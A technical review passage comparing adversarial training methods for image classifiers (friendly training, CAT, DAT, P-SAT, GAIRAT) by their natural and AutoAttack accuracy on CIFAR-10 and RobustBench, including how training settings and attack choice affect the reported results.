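|---|---|
| PGD-10 on cross-entropy | 53.58% |
| PGD-1000 on cross-entropy | 52.41% |
| PGD-1000 on the C&W loss | 50.58% |
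| AutoAttack | 48.51% |

Running the attack for a hundred times as many steps lowered accuracy by 1.2 points. Changing the attack's loss while keeping the number of steps fixed lowered it by another 1.8 points, and AutoAttack lowered it by two more.

The gradient of cross-entropy shows why. With respect to the logits, it is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_y}=p_y-1,\qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_j}=p_j\quad (j\ne y).$$

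An attack that follows this gradient lowers the logit of the right label and raises the logit of each wrong label in proportion to that label's probability. Suppose the network gives an altered picture of a cat the probabilities cat 0.40, dog 0.20, and 0.10 for each of four other animals. Only a third of the upward push goes to "dog", the label closest to overtaking "cat". The rest goes to the other four labels, and the pixel changes that raise their logits may lower the logit of "dog". The C&W loss uses only the logits of "dog" and "cat" here, so an attack that follows it directly raises the logit of "dog" relative to that of "cat".

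After PGD on cross-entropy, AutoAttack's standard version runs a targeted attack that tries to reach one wrong label at a time, so even a label the network initially ranks third gets a full attempt. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022) reports accuracy after each attack for a ResNet-18 trained with a different method, which penalizes how much the network's outputs vary under attack. Accuracy fell from 51.56% after the cross-entropy attack to 48.84% after the targeted one, and FAB and Square Attack lowered it no further.

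Pang and colleagues report only AutoAttack's combined score for the friendly networks, so there is no direct evidence that the targeted attack also exposed them. It is still a reasonable guess, because friendly training usually did better under PGD-20 than under C&W in Zhang and colleagues' results.

In *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training*, Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2022) did run the component attacks separately, but on other methods that treat images differently according to how hard they are. These included GAIRAT, which also fails under attacks that rescale the logits. Most of the methods beat standard adversarial training under PGD but lost to it under the strongest attack. Kanai and colleagues traced this to small gaps between the logit of the right label and the highest logit among the wrong ones, so a better attack has little to overcome.

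Their explanation may not carry over to friendly training. GAIRAT gives more weight to pictures near the decision boundary and less to the others. Friendly training weights all pictures equally but uses a milder attack on those that are easily fooled. This could also leave small gaps between logits, because the gradient that raises the right label's logit has size 1 − *p_y*. If the right label has a probability of 0.45 on a friendly example and 0.10 on a full-strength one, the gradient's size is 0.55 on the first and 0.90 on the second. Comparing the logit gaps of friendly and standard networks would be an easy way to check.

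### The leaderboard entry

The public AutoAttack rankings, which use the same test as Croce and colleagues' RobustBench leaderboard, also include friendly training. In 2020, Pang and colleagues copied the top entries and compared them with their own TRADES networks. All the networks below are WRN-34-10.

| Network | Test bound | Natural | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly training, released network | 8/255 | 84.52% | 53.51% |
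| TRADES, released network | 0.031 | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| TRADES, retrained by Pang and colleagues | 8/255 | 85.49% | 53.94% |
| TRADES, retrained by Pang and colleagues | 0.031 | 85.45% | 54.28% |

The entry lists the paper and the architecture but not the variant. Zhang and colleagues used WRN-32-10 to compare basic friendly training with standard training, and WRN-34-10 for the friendly versions of TRADES and MART. The latter two both had a median natural accuracy of 84.39% at ε_train = 16/255 and over 86% at 8/255, so the entry's 84.52% suggests 16/255. Friendly MART scored only 52.85% under C&W at that bound. AutoAttack is normally harder than C&W, so the entry's AutoAttack score of 53.51% would be surprising for friendly MART. Judging from these scores, the entry is almost certainly friendly TRADES with ε_train = 16/255.

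If so, the network on the leaderboard comes from the setting that favours robustness. It is 0.40 points less accurate than the released TRADES network on natural images and 0.43 points more accurate under AutoAttack. (TRADES was tested at a bound of 0.031, which is slightly easier than 8/255 and raises its score slightly.) Friendly TRADES stays robust under AutoAttack, but this comparison does not support the claim about natural accuracy, and differences this small could come from the choice of training run.

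The retrained TRADES network beats the friendly one on both measures, by 0.97 and 0.43 points. According to Pang and colleagues, it differs from the original TRADES only in its weight decay. Changing that one overlooked setting was enough to reverse the order, though the comparison isn't fair because friendly TRADES might have gained as much from the same change.

These are 2020 scores, and standard adversarial training has improved considerably since. In 2022, Kanai and colleagues combined it with adversarial weight perturbation, which also perturbs the network's weights during training. Their WRN-34-10 reached 87.8% natural accuracy and 55.0% accuracy under AutoAttack. The friendly network with the 40-and-70 schedule had half a percentage point more natural accuracy but almost five points less robust accuracy.

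### Settings that matter more than the method

Pang and colleagues reviewed the code and papers of about twenty adversarial training methods and found that the basic settings varied widely. They then changed one setting at a time. The table shows the effect of each change on a WRN-34-10 trained with standard adversarial training. The last row shows friendly training for comparison.

| Change | Natural | AutoAttack |
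|---|---|---|
| Weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.0005 | +0.20 | +5.76 |
| Weight decay from 0.0002 to 0.0005 | −0.07 | +3.47 |
| Batch normalisation in evaluation mode during the attack | +1.31 | −0.26 |
| Mild label smoothing (0.2) | +0.02 | +0.81 |
| Adam in place of SGD | −5.07 | −5.67 |
| Friendly training, three schedules | +2.18 to +2.74 | −2.75 to −2.00 |

Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each update. Raising it from the smallest commonly used value to the largest barely changed natural accuracy but added almost six points to accuracy under AutoAttack, about twice the drop from friendly training. With less weight decay, networks learned faster at first but started to overfit sooner. When Pang and colleagues cut the learning rate at epochs 40 and 45, before the overfitting began, the larger weight decay still gave better robustness.

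According to Pang and colleagues' survey, Mądry and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both used a weight decay of 0.0002, while DAT used 0.0001 and a learning rate ten times smaller. The robust accuracies in the original comparison table therefore reflect different settings as well as different methods. The gain in natural accuracy is more reliable, because weight decay has little effect on natural accuracy.

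All of those networks also look weak beside a well-tuned baseline. The best friendly network in the comparison with standard training scored 49.86% under PGD-20. Pang and colleagues' standard WRN-34-10 scored 52.19% under AutoAttack, a much harder test, though its natural accuracy was about one point lower.

Batch normalisation is the only setting in the table that raised natural accuracy by more than a percentage point. It rescales the values inside a network using their mean and variance. In training mode, it takes these from the current batch and updates a running average, which the network later uses on test images. In evaluation mode, it uses the running average without changing it. If the attack runs in training mode, every PGD step adds the statistics of unfinished adversarial examples to that average.

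Pang and colleagues compared the two modes on six architectures. Evaluation mode raised natural accuracy by 0.9 to 1.9 points and changed AutoAttack accuracy by at most 0.34 points in either direction. On WRN-34-10, it gained about half as much natural accuracy as friendly training and lost roughly a tenth as much robustness.

Some of friendly training's gain could come from batch normalisation. The default recipe ran attacks with the network in training mode, and friendly attacks take fewer steps, so they would add fewer intermediate adversarial examples to batch normalisation's running averages. Repeating the friendly runs with the network in evaluation mode during attacks would settle this.

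The choice of checkpoint, meaning the epoch whose weights one keeps, can matter as much. Rice, Wong and Kolter studied robust overfitting in 2020. Since robust accuracy on test pictures often peaks soon after the first cut in the learning rate, they recommended stopping training at the peak, which one can find by running PGD on a held-out set of pictures. (This is early stopping of the whole training run. Friendly training stops the attack on a single picture.)

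Pang and colleagues' summary of that year's benchmarks says that stopping standard adversarial training at the right epoch gave it almost all the extra robustness reported for newer methods, including TRADES. The published TRADES code already stopped one epoch after cutting the learning rate. Mądry and colleagues' recipe did not stop early and ran for another 100 epochs after the first cut. Friendly training ran for only 60 epochs after its first cut, so the standard baseline in the original comparison had more time to overfit.

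The retest removes most of this problem by choosing the best epoch for every network, but it chooses by robustness to PGD-10. If a friendly network looks best under PGD-10 at one epoch but is most robust under AutoAttack at another, the retest uses the wrong epoch and exaggerates the loss in robustness. Choosing by robustness to a C&W attack would be a better check.

Even careful groups get different baselines. Pang and colleagues measured 48.51% accuracy under AutoAttack for a standard ResNet-18. Wang and colleagues, in *Robust Alignment*, measured 46.74%, averaged over three runs, with the same architecture and the same rule for choosing the epoch. This 1.8-point difference is nearly as large as the loss from friendly training, so comparing a friendly network with another paper's baseline can easily give the wrong answer.

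### Retests from 2025 and 2026

More recent comparisons tend to leave out friendly training. *Ignition Phase* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), from a different group, came closest by testing CAT, the curriculum method that moves from weak to strong attacks. Its version of CAT made the attack harder whenever validation accuracy stopped improving. The paper also tested TRADES, MART and adversarial distributional training, but not friendly training.

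| CIFAR-10 | Natural | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 71.03% | 41.01% | 35.70% |
| CAT | 73.02% | 40.65% | 34.61% |
| Natural training first, then adversarial | 72.41% | 41.17% | 36.57% |

CAT follows the same pattern as friendly training did in 2020. Natural accuracy rises by two points, while robust accuracy barely falls under PGD-20 and falls by about one point under AutoAttack. Wang and colleagues conclude that curriculum methods often improve natural accuracy without a reliable gain in robustness.

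The last row is their own method, which trains on natural images for the first 20 of 100 epochs and then switches to full-strength attacks. It raised natural accuracy by 1.4 points and AutoAttack accuracy by 0.9. In two other comparisons on CIFAR-10, it raised natural accuracy by 1.7 and 2.8 points, with AutoAttack accuracy about the same or slightly higher. Friendly training at τ = 0 also begins close to natural training, so these results suggest that an easy start could help if full-strength attacks follow early enough.

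But the baselines are very weak. Pang and colleagues' standard ResNet-18 was more than 11 points more accurate on natural images and almost 13 points more accurate under AutoAttack. Wang and colleagues trained with Adam, which had lowered ResNet-18's AutoAttack accuracy by 4.5 points in the earlier tests. They also took their networks from a library whose ResNets are designed for larger images and shrink a 32-by-32 image to 8 by 8 before most of the processing starts. A method that speeds up learning can help more in such a set-up, and Pang and colleagues, who used a stronger training recipe, found almost no benefit from a gentle start.

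*FastAT Benchmark* (2026) has tighter controls and compares more than twenty "fast" methods, which are designed to reduce the computation adversarial training needs. Friendly training isn't one of them. The three methods with the highest natural accuracy had some of the lowest scores under AutoAttack on all three datasets. The benchmark also includes standard adversarial training with and without weight averaging, which keeps a running average of the network's weights. On CIFAR-10, averaging lowered natural accuracy from 85.35% to 82.36% and raised AutoAttack accuracy from 44.33% to 50.49%. So a change that doesn't alter the training attack can shift both accuracies by more than friendly training did on WRN-34-10.

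The 2026 experiment on boundary samples in *Robust Alignment* may explain why friendly training loses robustness. Wang and colleagues could weaken the attack with almost no loss of robustness only on pictures where a change of 0.8/255 was enough to fool the network. Friendly training weakens it on other pictures too. With steps of 2/255, a picture that first fools the network after two steps has changed by up to 4/255, which is five times that threshold but only half the permitted bound. At τ = 0 the attack stops there, so the network never trains on stronger perturbations of that picture, even though it probably needed to.

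## Do other methods that adapt the attack to each example do better?

Most of these methods produce networks that are less robust under AutoAttack than those from standard adversarial training with the same settings. Several groups proposed the methods between 2018 and 2021, either to change the training attack as the network learns or to change how much each attacked picture counts. The main exception stops attacks early, as friendly training does, but returns to the full attack well before training ends.

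### Strengthening the attack over time

Curriculum adversarial training (CAT) increases the number of PGD steps as training proceeds. In *Curriculum Adversarial Training* (2018), Cai, Du and colleagues divided training into lessons. Lesson 0 uses unaltered pictures, lesson 1 adds a one-step attack, and on CIFAR-10 the lessons continue up to seven steps. After each epoch, they measured the share of validation pictures that survived every attack used so far. When this share had not risen for ten epochs, they returned to the best weights and began the next lesson.

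The early lessons use few attack steps but can still be hard. An attack with *k* steps has a step size of ε/*k*, so even a one-step attack can reach the edge of the ε-ball. Later lessons search the ball more carefully but go no further. Friendly training instead begins with perturbations well inside the ball.

Cai and colleagues reported 69.27% worst-case accuracy on CIFAR-10 for DenseNet-161, a network with 161 layers, compared with 46.18% for standard adversarial training. (A picture counted only if it survived PGD with up to 100 steps, the C&W attack and attacks made without access to the weights.) Natural accuracy was 90.36%, about five points below natural training. But CAT combines the curriculum with two other techniques, and testing them separately gave a different picture:

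| DenseNet-161 on CIFAR-10 | Worst-case accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 46.18% |
| Curriculum alone | 41.40% |
| Curriculum with mixed batches | 1.20% |
| Curriculum with rounding | 61.25% |
| Curriculum with both (CAT) | 69.27% |

Mixed batches contain examples from all the lessons so far, to stop the network forgetting the earlier ones. The network trained with the curriculum and mixed batches scored 73.05% against attacks of up to seven steps, but close to 0% when Cai and colleagues added stronger attacks.

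Rounding reduces each colour value to one of 16 levels before the image enters the network. It accounts for most of CAT's gain, but robustness gained this way is suspect because a rounding function is flat almost everywhere and gives a gradient-based attack no direction to follow. In *SAT*, Sitawarin, Chakraborty and Wagner (2021) found that CAT hides gradients from attacks, and they left it out of their comparison. In the 2025 retest by Wang and colleagues, CAT raised natural accuracy but not robustness.

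Dynamic adversarial training, or DAT, which Wang, Ma and colleagues proposed in 2019, adapts how thoroughly PGD searches. Write δ for the perturbation so far and *g* for the gradient of the loss at the altered picture. The convergence score is

$$c=\epsilon\|g\|_1-\langle\delta,g\rangle .$$

The first term is the largest value that the second can take inside the ε-ball, so the score is zero when every pixel value with a nonzero gradient has moved as far as the ε-ball allows in the direction that raises the loss. DAT stops the attack once the score falls to a threshold, and lowers that threshold during training. Sitawarin and colleagues lowered the threshold from 0.5 to 0 over 80 epochs when they ran DAT on CIFAR-10.

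This rule doesn't depend on whether the network misclassifies the picture. If the network is very confident about a picture, the gradient may be so small that the score is below 0.5 before the first step. DAT then trains on the unaltered picture, while friendly training would use all ten steps if the network kept classifying the picture correctly.

### ATES and SAT

Sitawarin, Chakraborty and Wagner's first version of their method, in 2020, had the name ATES, for adversarial training with early stopping. Zhang and colleagues describe it as an independent proposal that supports their own formulation. The 2021 version, smooth adversarial training or SAT, has two forms. The more successful one, P-SAT, stops PGD when

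$$\max_{j\ne y}p_j(x')-p_y(x')>\lambda ,$$

that is, when the most likely wrong label leads the right one by more than λ. At λ = 0, the attack stops at the first mistake, like friendly training at τ = 0. At λ = 1 the condition can never hold, so every picture gets the full attack.

Friendly training minimizes the loss among mistakes that are bad enough, while P-SAT maximizes the loss subject to a limit on how bad the mistake can be. With two classes, this limit amounts to capping the loss at −log((1 − λ)/2), which is 0.69 at λ = 0 and 1.39 at λ = 0.5. Sitawarin and colleagues show that early stopping solves the capped problem in this case, because all points beyond the cap are equally good. With more classes, early stopping only approximates the solution.

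The two-pixel classifier from the introduction shows how the rules differ. The picture is (0.50, 0.40) and ε = 0.10. Each step is 0.01, except in CAT's first lesson, which uses a single step of 0.10.

| Rule | Steps | Altered picture | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly training, τ = 0 | 3 | (0.47, 0.43) | 0.74 |
| P-SAT, λ = 0 | 3 | (0.47, 0.43) | 0.74 |
| P-SAT, λ = 1/3 | 6 | (0.44, 0.46) | 1.10 |
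| DAT, threshold 0.5 | 7 | (0.43, 0.47) | 1.24 |
| P-SAT, λ = 1 | 10 | (0.40, 0.50) | 1.70 |
| CAT, lesson 1 | 1 | (0.40, 0.50) | 1.70 |

λ, unlike τ, means the same thing for every picture and network because it is a difference in probability. P-SAT raises λ from 0 to 1. On Wide ResNet, it reaches the full attack by epoch 50 or 70 of 100, depending on the schedule, whereas Zhang and colleagues' basic method ended at τ = 2.

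### Does a smoother loss explain the results?

Sitawarin and colleagues justify the easy start with a bound from *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*. Let ℓ_ε(θ) be the highest loss in a picture's ε-ball when the network has weights θ. Then

$$\|\nabla_\theta\ell_\epsilon(\theta_1)-\nabla_\theta\ell_\epsilon(\theta_2)\|\le L_{\theta\theta}\|\theta_1-\theta_2\|+2\epsilon L_{\theta x},$$

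where the two constants *L* limit how quickly the ordinary loss gradient changes with the weights and with the input. If θ₁ and θ₂ are almost identical, the first term is close to zero, but the second is unchanged. After a tiny update, the worst-case picture can jump to another part of the ball, and the gradient can jump with it. A smaller ε limits the size of the jump. Sitawarin and colleagues argue that weak early attacks should therefore lead training towards flat regions of the loss, where networks often do better on new data.

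They tested this by measuring the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which shows how quickly the gradient changes in the direction where it changes fastest. Late in training, this eigenvalue was smallest for P-SAT and largest for standard adversarial training. It was in between for H-SAT, the other form of the method, which limits the eigenvalue directly.

Smoothness is less clearly linked to performance on new pictures. The gap between robust accuracy on training and test pictures was 2.08 points for H-SAT, 2.33 for P-SAT and 2.42 for standard training. Sitawarin and colleagues call this order consistent with the smoothness measurements, but P-SAT had the smoothest loss and H-SAT had the smallest gap. The difference between P-SAT and standard training is also well within the reported error of about 0.2 points on each. P-SAT did smooth the loss, but these results don't show that the smoothing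 caused any gain in accuracy.

The accuracy results are more encouraging. Compared with standard adversarial training, P-SAT raised natural accuracy by 0.7 points and accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.0 point on WRN-34-10. On a 20-layer ResNet, it raised natural accuracy by 3.3 points and lowered accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.65 points, a smaller loss than friendly training had on ResNet-18 for a similar gain in natural accuracy.

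The differences were greater at larger bounds. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet with pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, P-SAT raised natural accuracy from 49.10% to 72.20% and AutoAttack accuracy from 28.00% to 31.25% at a bound of 16/255. DAT also raised both, to 66.20% and 30.30%. On MNIST at a bound of 0.45, standard training got stuck and gave every picture the same label, while P-SAT reached 97.87% natural and 58.50% robust accuracy, so an easy start can make training work where it would otherwise fail. On CIFAR-10 at 16/255 and 24/255, however, P-SAT gained natural accuracy but lost 1.4 and 3.0 points of robustness.

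P-SAT's small gain on Wide ResNet is less certain. Sitawarin and colleagues don't report how much the results vary across repeated runs, and they moved P-SAT's schedule earlier for this network after finding that it helped. Pang and colleagues' standard WRN-34-10 had reached 52.19% accuracy under AutoAttack, 1.4 points more than P-SAT, with 0.8 points less natural accuracy, so a better-tuned baseline might remove the gain.

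### A separate ε for each picture

Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman proposed instance-adaptive adversarial training in 2019. As Sitawarin and colleagues describe it, every training picture starts with its own small ε, which rises for the next epoch if the network classifies the attacked picture correctly and falls if it doesn't. Each ε should settle near the picture's distance from the decision boundary. For the two-pixel picture, this distance is 0.025, a quarter of the permitted change.

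The method therefore no longer trains for robustness at 8/255 on images that are too close to the decision boundary for that radius. Friendly training at τ = 0 has much the same effect, but it recomputes where to stop the attack in each epoch instead of storing an ε for each image.

Cheng and colleagues' customized adversarial training (2020) is a similar method that leaves ε unchanged after a mistake and also softens the training labels. When Sitawarin and colleagues tested it on WRN-34-10, it had the highest natural accuracy of the methods they compared, 89.61%, but only 34.78% accuracy under AutoAttack, 15 points below standard adversarial training. On MNIST, its robust accuracy was zero. They suspect that the softened labels hide gradients from PGD, and also attribute the low robustness to keeping examples at the boundary. The result doesn't directly apply to Balaji and colleagues' method,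 which doesn't soften labels.

Max-margin adversarial training (MMA) also gives each picture its own ε, equal to the picture's current distance from the decision boundary, but is designed to increase it. It finds the shortest perturbation that changes the network's answer and trains on the picture with that perturbation added, which pushes the boundary away from the picture. MMA was among the methods that Kanai and colleagues found less robust than standard training under the strongest attack.

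### Changing the weights instead of the attack

GAIRAT, the method in *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training*, comes from a group led by Jingfeng Zhang, the lead author of the friendly training paper. It usually keeps the full PGD attack and changes how much each picture counts in the loss. The idea is that even large networks have too little capacity to fit every adversarial example. Late in training, the network classifies most pictures correctly even under attack, and continuing to learn from them can leave too little capacity for the few near the decision boundary.

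For each picture, GAIRAT counts the steps κ that PGD needs to fool the network. In the Wide ResNet experiments, the weight before normalisation was

$$\omega=\frac{1+\tanh\big(5(1-2\kappa/K)\big)}{2},$$

where *K* = 10 is the number of steps in the full attack.

| Steps needed, κ | 0 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight, ω | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.00005 |

A picture that the network misclassifies before the attack gets about 22,000 times the weight of one that it classifies correctly through all ten steps. Training uses equal weights for the first 60 of 120 epochs so that the network can learn a reasonable boundary first.

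Zhang and colleagues trained WRN-32-10 five times with each method and reported the medians. These results are from the epoch with the highest PGD-20 accuracy. PGD+ takes 40 steps from each of five random starting points.

| Method | Natural | PGD-20 | PGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 86.92% | 51.96% | 51.28% |
| Friendly training | 89.16% | 51.24% | 46.14% |
| GAIRAT | 85.75% | 57.81% | 55.61% |
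| GAIRAT with friendly examples | 88.59% | 56.21% | 53.50% |

GAIRAT gained about six points of robustness under PGD-20 and lost about one point of natural accuracy. When combined with friendly examples, it beat standard training in every column of the results table, and Zhang and colleagues conjectured that the trade-off is not inevitable.

The row for friendly training agrees with Pang and colleagues' retest. Friendly training lost only 0.7 points under PGD-20 but 5.1 under PGD+, so its own lead author's data show a large loss of robustness. At the final epoch, when standard training had overfitted, the loss under PGD+ was 0.3 points.

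### What rescaling the logits revealed

Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, retrained GAIRAT on CIFAR-10 and changed one detail of the attack. They multiplied the network's logits by ten before computing the loss, which changes the gradient that PGD follows but not the predicted labels. They compared their results with the published final-epoch scores for PGD-20:

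| Training method | PGD-20, published | PGD-20, logits × 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 46.73% | 52.61% |
| Friendly training | 46.79% | 68.63% |
| GAIRAT | 53.76% | 43.89% |

GAIRAT's seven-point lead over standard training became a deficit of about three points once each network faced the more damaging version of the attack.

Hitaj and colleagues explain that GAIRAT had weakened the gradients PGD relies on, and that rescaling the logits restored them. In the earlier example of an altered cat, "dog" was twice as probable as each of the four other wrong labels but got a third of PGD's upward push. Multiplying the logits by ten raises each probability to the tenth power, and the softmax then makes them add up to 1 again. "Dog" now gets 99.6% of the push, and the attack behaves much more like C&W.

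Rescaling helps the attack when the logits are close together, as Kanai and colleagues found for GAIRAT. When they are far apart, it can make the gradient vanish, as in the introduction's example of logits multiplied by 1,000. The attack then fails on more pictures, which would explain why standard and friendly training seem more robust after rescaling. The large rise in friendly training's apparent robustness also makes it less likely that small logit gaps explain its losses under AutoAttack.

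Hitaj and colleagues didn't run AutoAttack on GAIRAT, but Gao, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training*, did. Two of them had also worked on GAIRAT. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with each method:

| Method | Natural | PGD | C&W | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 82.88% | 51.16% | 49.74% | 48.57% |
| GAIRAT | 80.97% | 56.29% | 45.77% | 32.57% |

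GAIRAT led by five points under PGD but trailed by 16 points under AutoAttack. Its paper reports a much higher AutoAttack score of 59.64%, but that network was trained with 500,000 extra images and with both PGD and C&W examples. The method that GAIRAT modified scored 59.53% with the same extra images, so the weights and C&W examples together added only 0.1 points.

### Why the weights backfired

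Gao and colleagues found that GAIRAT gave about four-fifths of the training pictures a weight below 0.2. The 10,000 pictures most vulnerable to PGD differed from the 10,000 most vulnerable to C&W. GAIRAT therefore gives little weight to some pictures that are safe from PGD but not from other attacks. When Gao and colleagues gave every picture a minimum weight and set separate weights for different attacks, accuracy under AutoAttack returned to 48.60%, almost exactly that of standard training.

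Kanai and colleagues offer another explanation. In a simplified model where training can move the logits directly, the gap between the right label's logit and the others grows roughly as the logarithm of the product of weight and training time. Giving a picture five times the weight adds only 1.6 to its gap, while cutting its weight to a thousandth subtracts 6.9. Extreme weights can therefore shrink the gaps for easy pictures much more than they widen the gaps for hard ones. In trained networks, Kanai and colleagues also found that weighting reduced the gaps for easy pictures without increasing them for hard ones.

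They instead changed the loss for hard pictures to one that treats each label as a separate yes-or-no question. In the simplified model, the gap eventually grows twice as fast under this loss, regardless of the weights. Their method was more robust to AutoAttack than standard training was, so emphasizing hard pictures can improve robustness.

More PGD steps would not have revealed GAIRAT's weakness, since its accuracy levelled off as Zhang and colleagues increased the attack to 100 steps. GAIRAT used PGD on cross-entropy to decide how much weight to give each picture in training. The tests used the same attack, so they missed the weakness on pictures that had received little weight. Any method that uses an attack to select, weaken or weight its examples needs testing with an attack that uses a different loss.

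Testing with one rescaled attack isn't enough either, because multiplying the logits by ten makes networks from standard and friendly adversarial training look more robust than they are. Hitaj and colleagues tried factors from 0.01 to 100 and compared each network's lowest accuracy across them.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that GAIRAT resists PGD better than it resists some other attacks, and argue that no one can expect training against one attack to stop them all. That is fair as a point about training, but a real attacker can choose any method, so a gain that exists only under PGD offers little protection.

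### Comparing the methods

*Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) groups friendly training with CAT and says such methods improve natural accuracy while preserving robustness. The strongest tests support the claim about accuracy better than the claim about robustness.

All scores in the table are for CIFAR-10. Only rows with the same letter can be compared fairly, because they share a training recipe. Rows marked "none" can't be compared with any other row. Group A comes from Sitawarin and colleagues (WRN-34-10), B from Pang and colleagues (WRN-34-10), C from Gao and colleagues (ResNet-18) and D from the 2025 retest by Wang and colleagues.

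| Recipe | Method | What it adapts | Natural | Robust | Strongest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Standard | Nothing | 86.18% | 49.72% | AutoAttack |
| A | DAT | Convergence score at which PGD stops | 86.72% | 45.38% | AutoAttack |
| A | Customized | ε for each picture | 89.61% | 34.78% | AutoAttack |
| A | P-SAT | Probability gap at which PGD stops | 86.84% | 50.75% | AutoAttack |
| B | Standard | Nothing | 86.07% | 52.19% | AutoAttack |
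| B | Friendly, τ raised at epochs 40 and 70 | Steps after the first mistake | 88.29% | 50.19% | AutoAttack |
| C | Standard | Nothing | 82.88% | 48.57% | AutoAttack |
| C | GAIRAT | Weight of each picture | 80.97% | 32.57% | AutoAttack |
| D | Standard | Nothing | 71.03% | 35.70% | AutoAttack |
| D | CAT | Number of PGD steps | 73.02% | 34.61% | AutoAttack |
| None | CAT with rounding, DenseNet-161 | Number of PGD steps | 90.36% | 69.27% | Cai and colleagues' own set |
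| None | MMA | ε for each picture | – | Below standard training | AutoAttack components |
| None | Instance-adaptive | ε for each picture | – | – | – |

P-SAT and friendly training never appear in the same group of the table, so it can't show which is better. Relative to their own baselines, P-SAT slightly improved both natural accuracy and robustness, while friendly training gained natural accuracy but lost robustness. P-SAT's return to the full attack may explain the difference. Raising τ to 10 for the last third of friendly training would be a simple test of this.

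## How much accuracy do the best robust models still give up?

The most robust CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench classifies 93.6% of unaltered pictures correctly and 75.28% under AutoAttack at 8/255. Naturally trained networks of similar design score about two percentage points higher on unaltered pictures, and the best naturally trained network of any design scores about six points higher. The drop in natural accuracy is usually larger on harder datasets.

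Most of this evidence comes from *VanillaBench*, Bunzel's comparison of 186 RobustBench models with naturally trained ones. The models date from 2018 to 2024, and Bunzel reports that the leaderboard had none newer when he made the comparison in July 2026. We therefore have to judge the methods of 2025 and 2026 against their own baselines.

### Against the same network, trained naturally

RobustBench sorts models into tracks by dataset and attack type. Bunzel calculates each robust model's gap as its natural accuracy minus that of a naturally trained reference network, so a negative gap means the robust model is less accurate.

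| Track | Models | Mean natural accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Mean gap, all matches | Mean gap, direct matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | −7.59 | −7.92 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | −3.50 | −4.04 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | −17.47 | −13.96 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | −8.52 | −8.52 |

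A direct match compares two networks with the same architecture. For WRN-28-10, for example, the reference accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 96.0%. Nobody has published a natural accuracy for some of the larger networks, so Bunzel uses a proxy, a related architecture whose accuracy is known. For instance, the proxy for WRN-70-16 is WRN-40-8, at 95.34%. He found 90 direct matches and 94 proxies, and left two models unmatched.

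The proxies probably understate how much accuracy the largest CIFAR-10 networks give up, since WRN-40-8 is much smaller than WRN-70-16 and less accurate than WRN-28-10. On CIFAR-100, a mistake seems to overstate the loss. The leading model has 75.13% natural accuracy, and Bunzel puts it 20.21 points below its match. That implies a reference of 95.34%, which is exactly WRN-40-8's score on CIFAR-10. Even WRN-28-10 reaches only 80.75% on CIFAR-100, which would make the gap 5.6 points. The mean loss of 17.47 points is therefore probably too large. The direct matches give a safer figure of about 14 points, though they cover only ten models.

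Bunzel counts two robust models that exceed their reference's natural accuracy, one by 0.40 points on the ℓ2 track and one by 0.39 on ImageNet. His figures show a third, the leading ℓ2 model, which has 95.51% natural accuracy against a reference of 95.34%. Both ℓ2 comparisons use proxy references, and the best directly matched model on that track is 0.84 points below its reference. The ImageNet comparison is a direct match, but for many ImageNet networks Bunzel used the accuracy from an original training recipe instead of a later, improved one. A robust model trained with a newer recipe could beat such a reference even if robustness still lowered its accuracy.

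These three are the closest anyone has come to the stronger reading of "no trade-off", and none of them is a controlled comparison. Many of the leading robust models also learned from millions of extra pictures that their naturally trained references never had. (Readers who look up *VanillaBench* should rely on its tables. One figure caption says that no robust CIFAR-10 model exceeds 64% natural accuracy, when the mean is 87.49%.)

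### The current leaders

The leading model in every track uses an addition that Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, apply to a network after training. Here are the four leaders beside the most accurate naturally trained network on each dataset:

| Track | Network | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy | Best natural network | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | WRN-94-16 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.50% | −5.9 |
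| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | WRN-70-16 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 99.50% | −4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | WRN-70-16 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% | −21.0 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | Swin-L | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% | −12.2 |

Robustness isn't the only cause of these gaps, because the best naturally trained networks also have different architectures, and some were trained on huge external photo datasets. But someone choosing a model to deploy would still face the full gap.

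HyperAI's *Adversarial Robustness On Cifar 10*, a list of published scores, includes a network with a higher robust accuracy of 82.6% under AutoAttack. That network switches its units on and off at random. RobustBench excludes randomised models because the randomness can make gradient-based attacks fail without making the network more robust.

### Norm, bound and dataset

The gap is smallest on the ℓ2 track. The ℓ2 norm measures the size of a perturbation as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. With a limit of 0.5, an attacker can change one colour value by about 127 levels, or all 3,072 values by about 2.3 levels each. The ℓ∞ attacker can change all of them by 8 levels, which is an ℓ2 length of 1.74. Bunzel therefore treats the ℓ2 limit as a weaker threat, and the networks that face it keep more natural accuracy.

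CIFAR-100 has as many training images as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes instead of 10, so each class has 500 examples instead of 5,000. Even without the suspect proxies, its mean gap is nearly twice that of CIFAR-10 at the same bound. This fits the idea that robust learning needs more data than natural learning.

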